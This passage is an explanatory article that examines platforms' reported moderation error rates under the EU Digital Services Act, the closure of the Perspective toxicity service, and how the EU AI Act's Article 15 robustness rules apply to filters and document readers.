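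Worldwide, TikTok removed 204.5 million videos in the third quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.95 million after further review, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. The reinstated videos were 4.4% of those removed, or nearly 100,000 a day. The true number of wrongful removals may be higher, because some people never appeal. The figures don't show how many of the mistakes came from defences against disguised text, and most are probably unrelated to it.

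### What the platforms' error rates measure

According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rates of their automated moderation. Since the second half of 2025, they have had to use a common format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first of these reports from eight large social media platforms.

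Precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flagged, and accuracy is the share of all its decisions that were right. The first three columns below contain the platforms' own figures, and the last is calculated from them.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of counted items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
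| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube (user posts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

High accuracy can hide low recall. If 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, a system with Facebook's precision and recall would miss 480 of them and wrongly flag about 22 others. It would still be right 99.95% of the time, because nearly all the posts are harmless.

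The recall figures look comparable but probably aren't. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, and all three describe the same set of decisions, the share of counted items that broke the rules is

s = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R · (1 − P)/P]

For TikTok this gives 0.082 / (0.062 + 0.023), or about 96%. Almost everything TikTok counted had broken its rules, which can't be true of everything people post there. Its recall of 93.8% is also identical to the share of violating content that its software handled without human review. TikTok probably counted only violations it eventually found, so the calculation would leave out a disguised insult that neither the software nor a person noticed.

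YouTube seems to have counted a much broader set of posts, so its recall of 0.15% doesn't show that its filter is hundreds of times worse than TikTok's. Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same decisions, since the first two would imply an accuracy of at least 89%. They may be averages over different countries.

Figures from different periods can be just as hard to compare. For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and 99.2% accuracy. Six months later, it reported four times as many removals and 91.8% accuracy. The change is so large that the two reports probably measured different things.

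The reports also don't reliably show which errors affect people who write in a minority or second language. Platforms were supposed to give separate results for all 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram did so. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country. Even separate results for every language would group native speakers with learners, and standard German with its dialects.

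It is also unclear how much people contribute to the decisions. Platforms must send the EU a record of each moderation action and state whether the action was automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none of their records as fully automated, although their own reports described extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its records as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X acted on almost all the posts on the day they appeared.

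Independent reviews also provide evidence about moderation decisions, but only from a small and unusual group of cases. Under the DSA, users can take a dispute to a certified body outside the courts. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases in one period and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. Between April 2025 and March 2026, one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned 70% of the decisions to leave reported hate speech online, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*.

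People are more likely to pursue a case when they think the platform was clearly wrong, so these percentages are a poor measure of the platforms' overall error rates. They do show that abuse can stay online even after someone has reported it. In such cases, the platform's review failed, whether or not the writer had disguised the text to get past a filter.

### The end of Perspective

By 2021, Perspective was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Jigsaw, which operates it, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will run until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher limits after February and will not help users move directly to another service. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

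A site that uses Perspective therefore has to choose a replacement without knowing whether the new system has the same weaknesses. The site can't simply keep its old thresholds, because a score of 0.7 from another classifier may mean something different. Before switching, it could run both systems on its own past comments, including harmless ones and abuse that users had tried to disguise. After Perspective closes, researchers will also be unable to repeat the published attacks on it.

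### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the technical measures must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial inputs, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

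Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, suppliers must declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or prescribe a test. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

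High-risk systems include those in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and those used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. It doesn't list ordinary content moderation, so a platform's toxicity filter doesn't normally have to comply with Article 15.

Many document systems also fall outside the high-risk category. In its worked examples, the European Commission treats software that assesses a person's eligibility for unemployment benefit as high-risk, but not software that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement or manages health insurance claims. A private company's invoice reader would probably not be high-risk either.

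A program that only extracts text may be exempt even when a benefits office uses it, because the Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition* gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which is roughly what OCR does.

Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, as summarised by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a program loses the exemption if it is part of a larger AI system whose combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. An OCR program that feeds an automatic eligibility score could therefore fall under Article 15, while the same program might be exempt if a case handler reads the pages and makes the decision.

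The requirements don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

The amendment, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office could therefore keep using an older system for nearly four more years before Article 15 requires any protection against altered documents.

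Under the amendment, regulators must also treat a high-risk system as satisfying Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, and meets certain conditions in that law. Those requirements include the rule on adversarial inputs, so a buyer who wants to know how a document reader handles altered pages should ask for test results.
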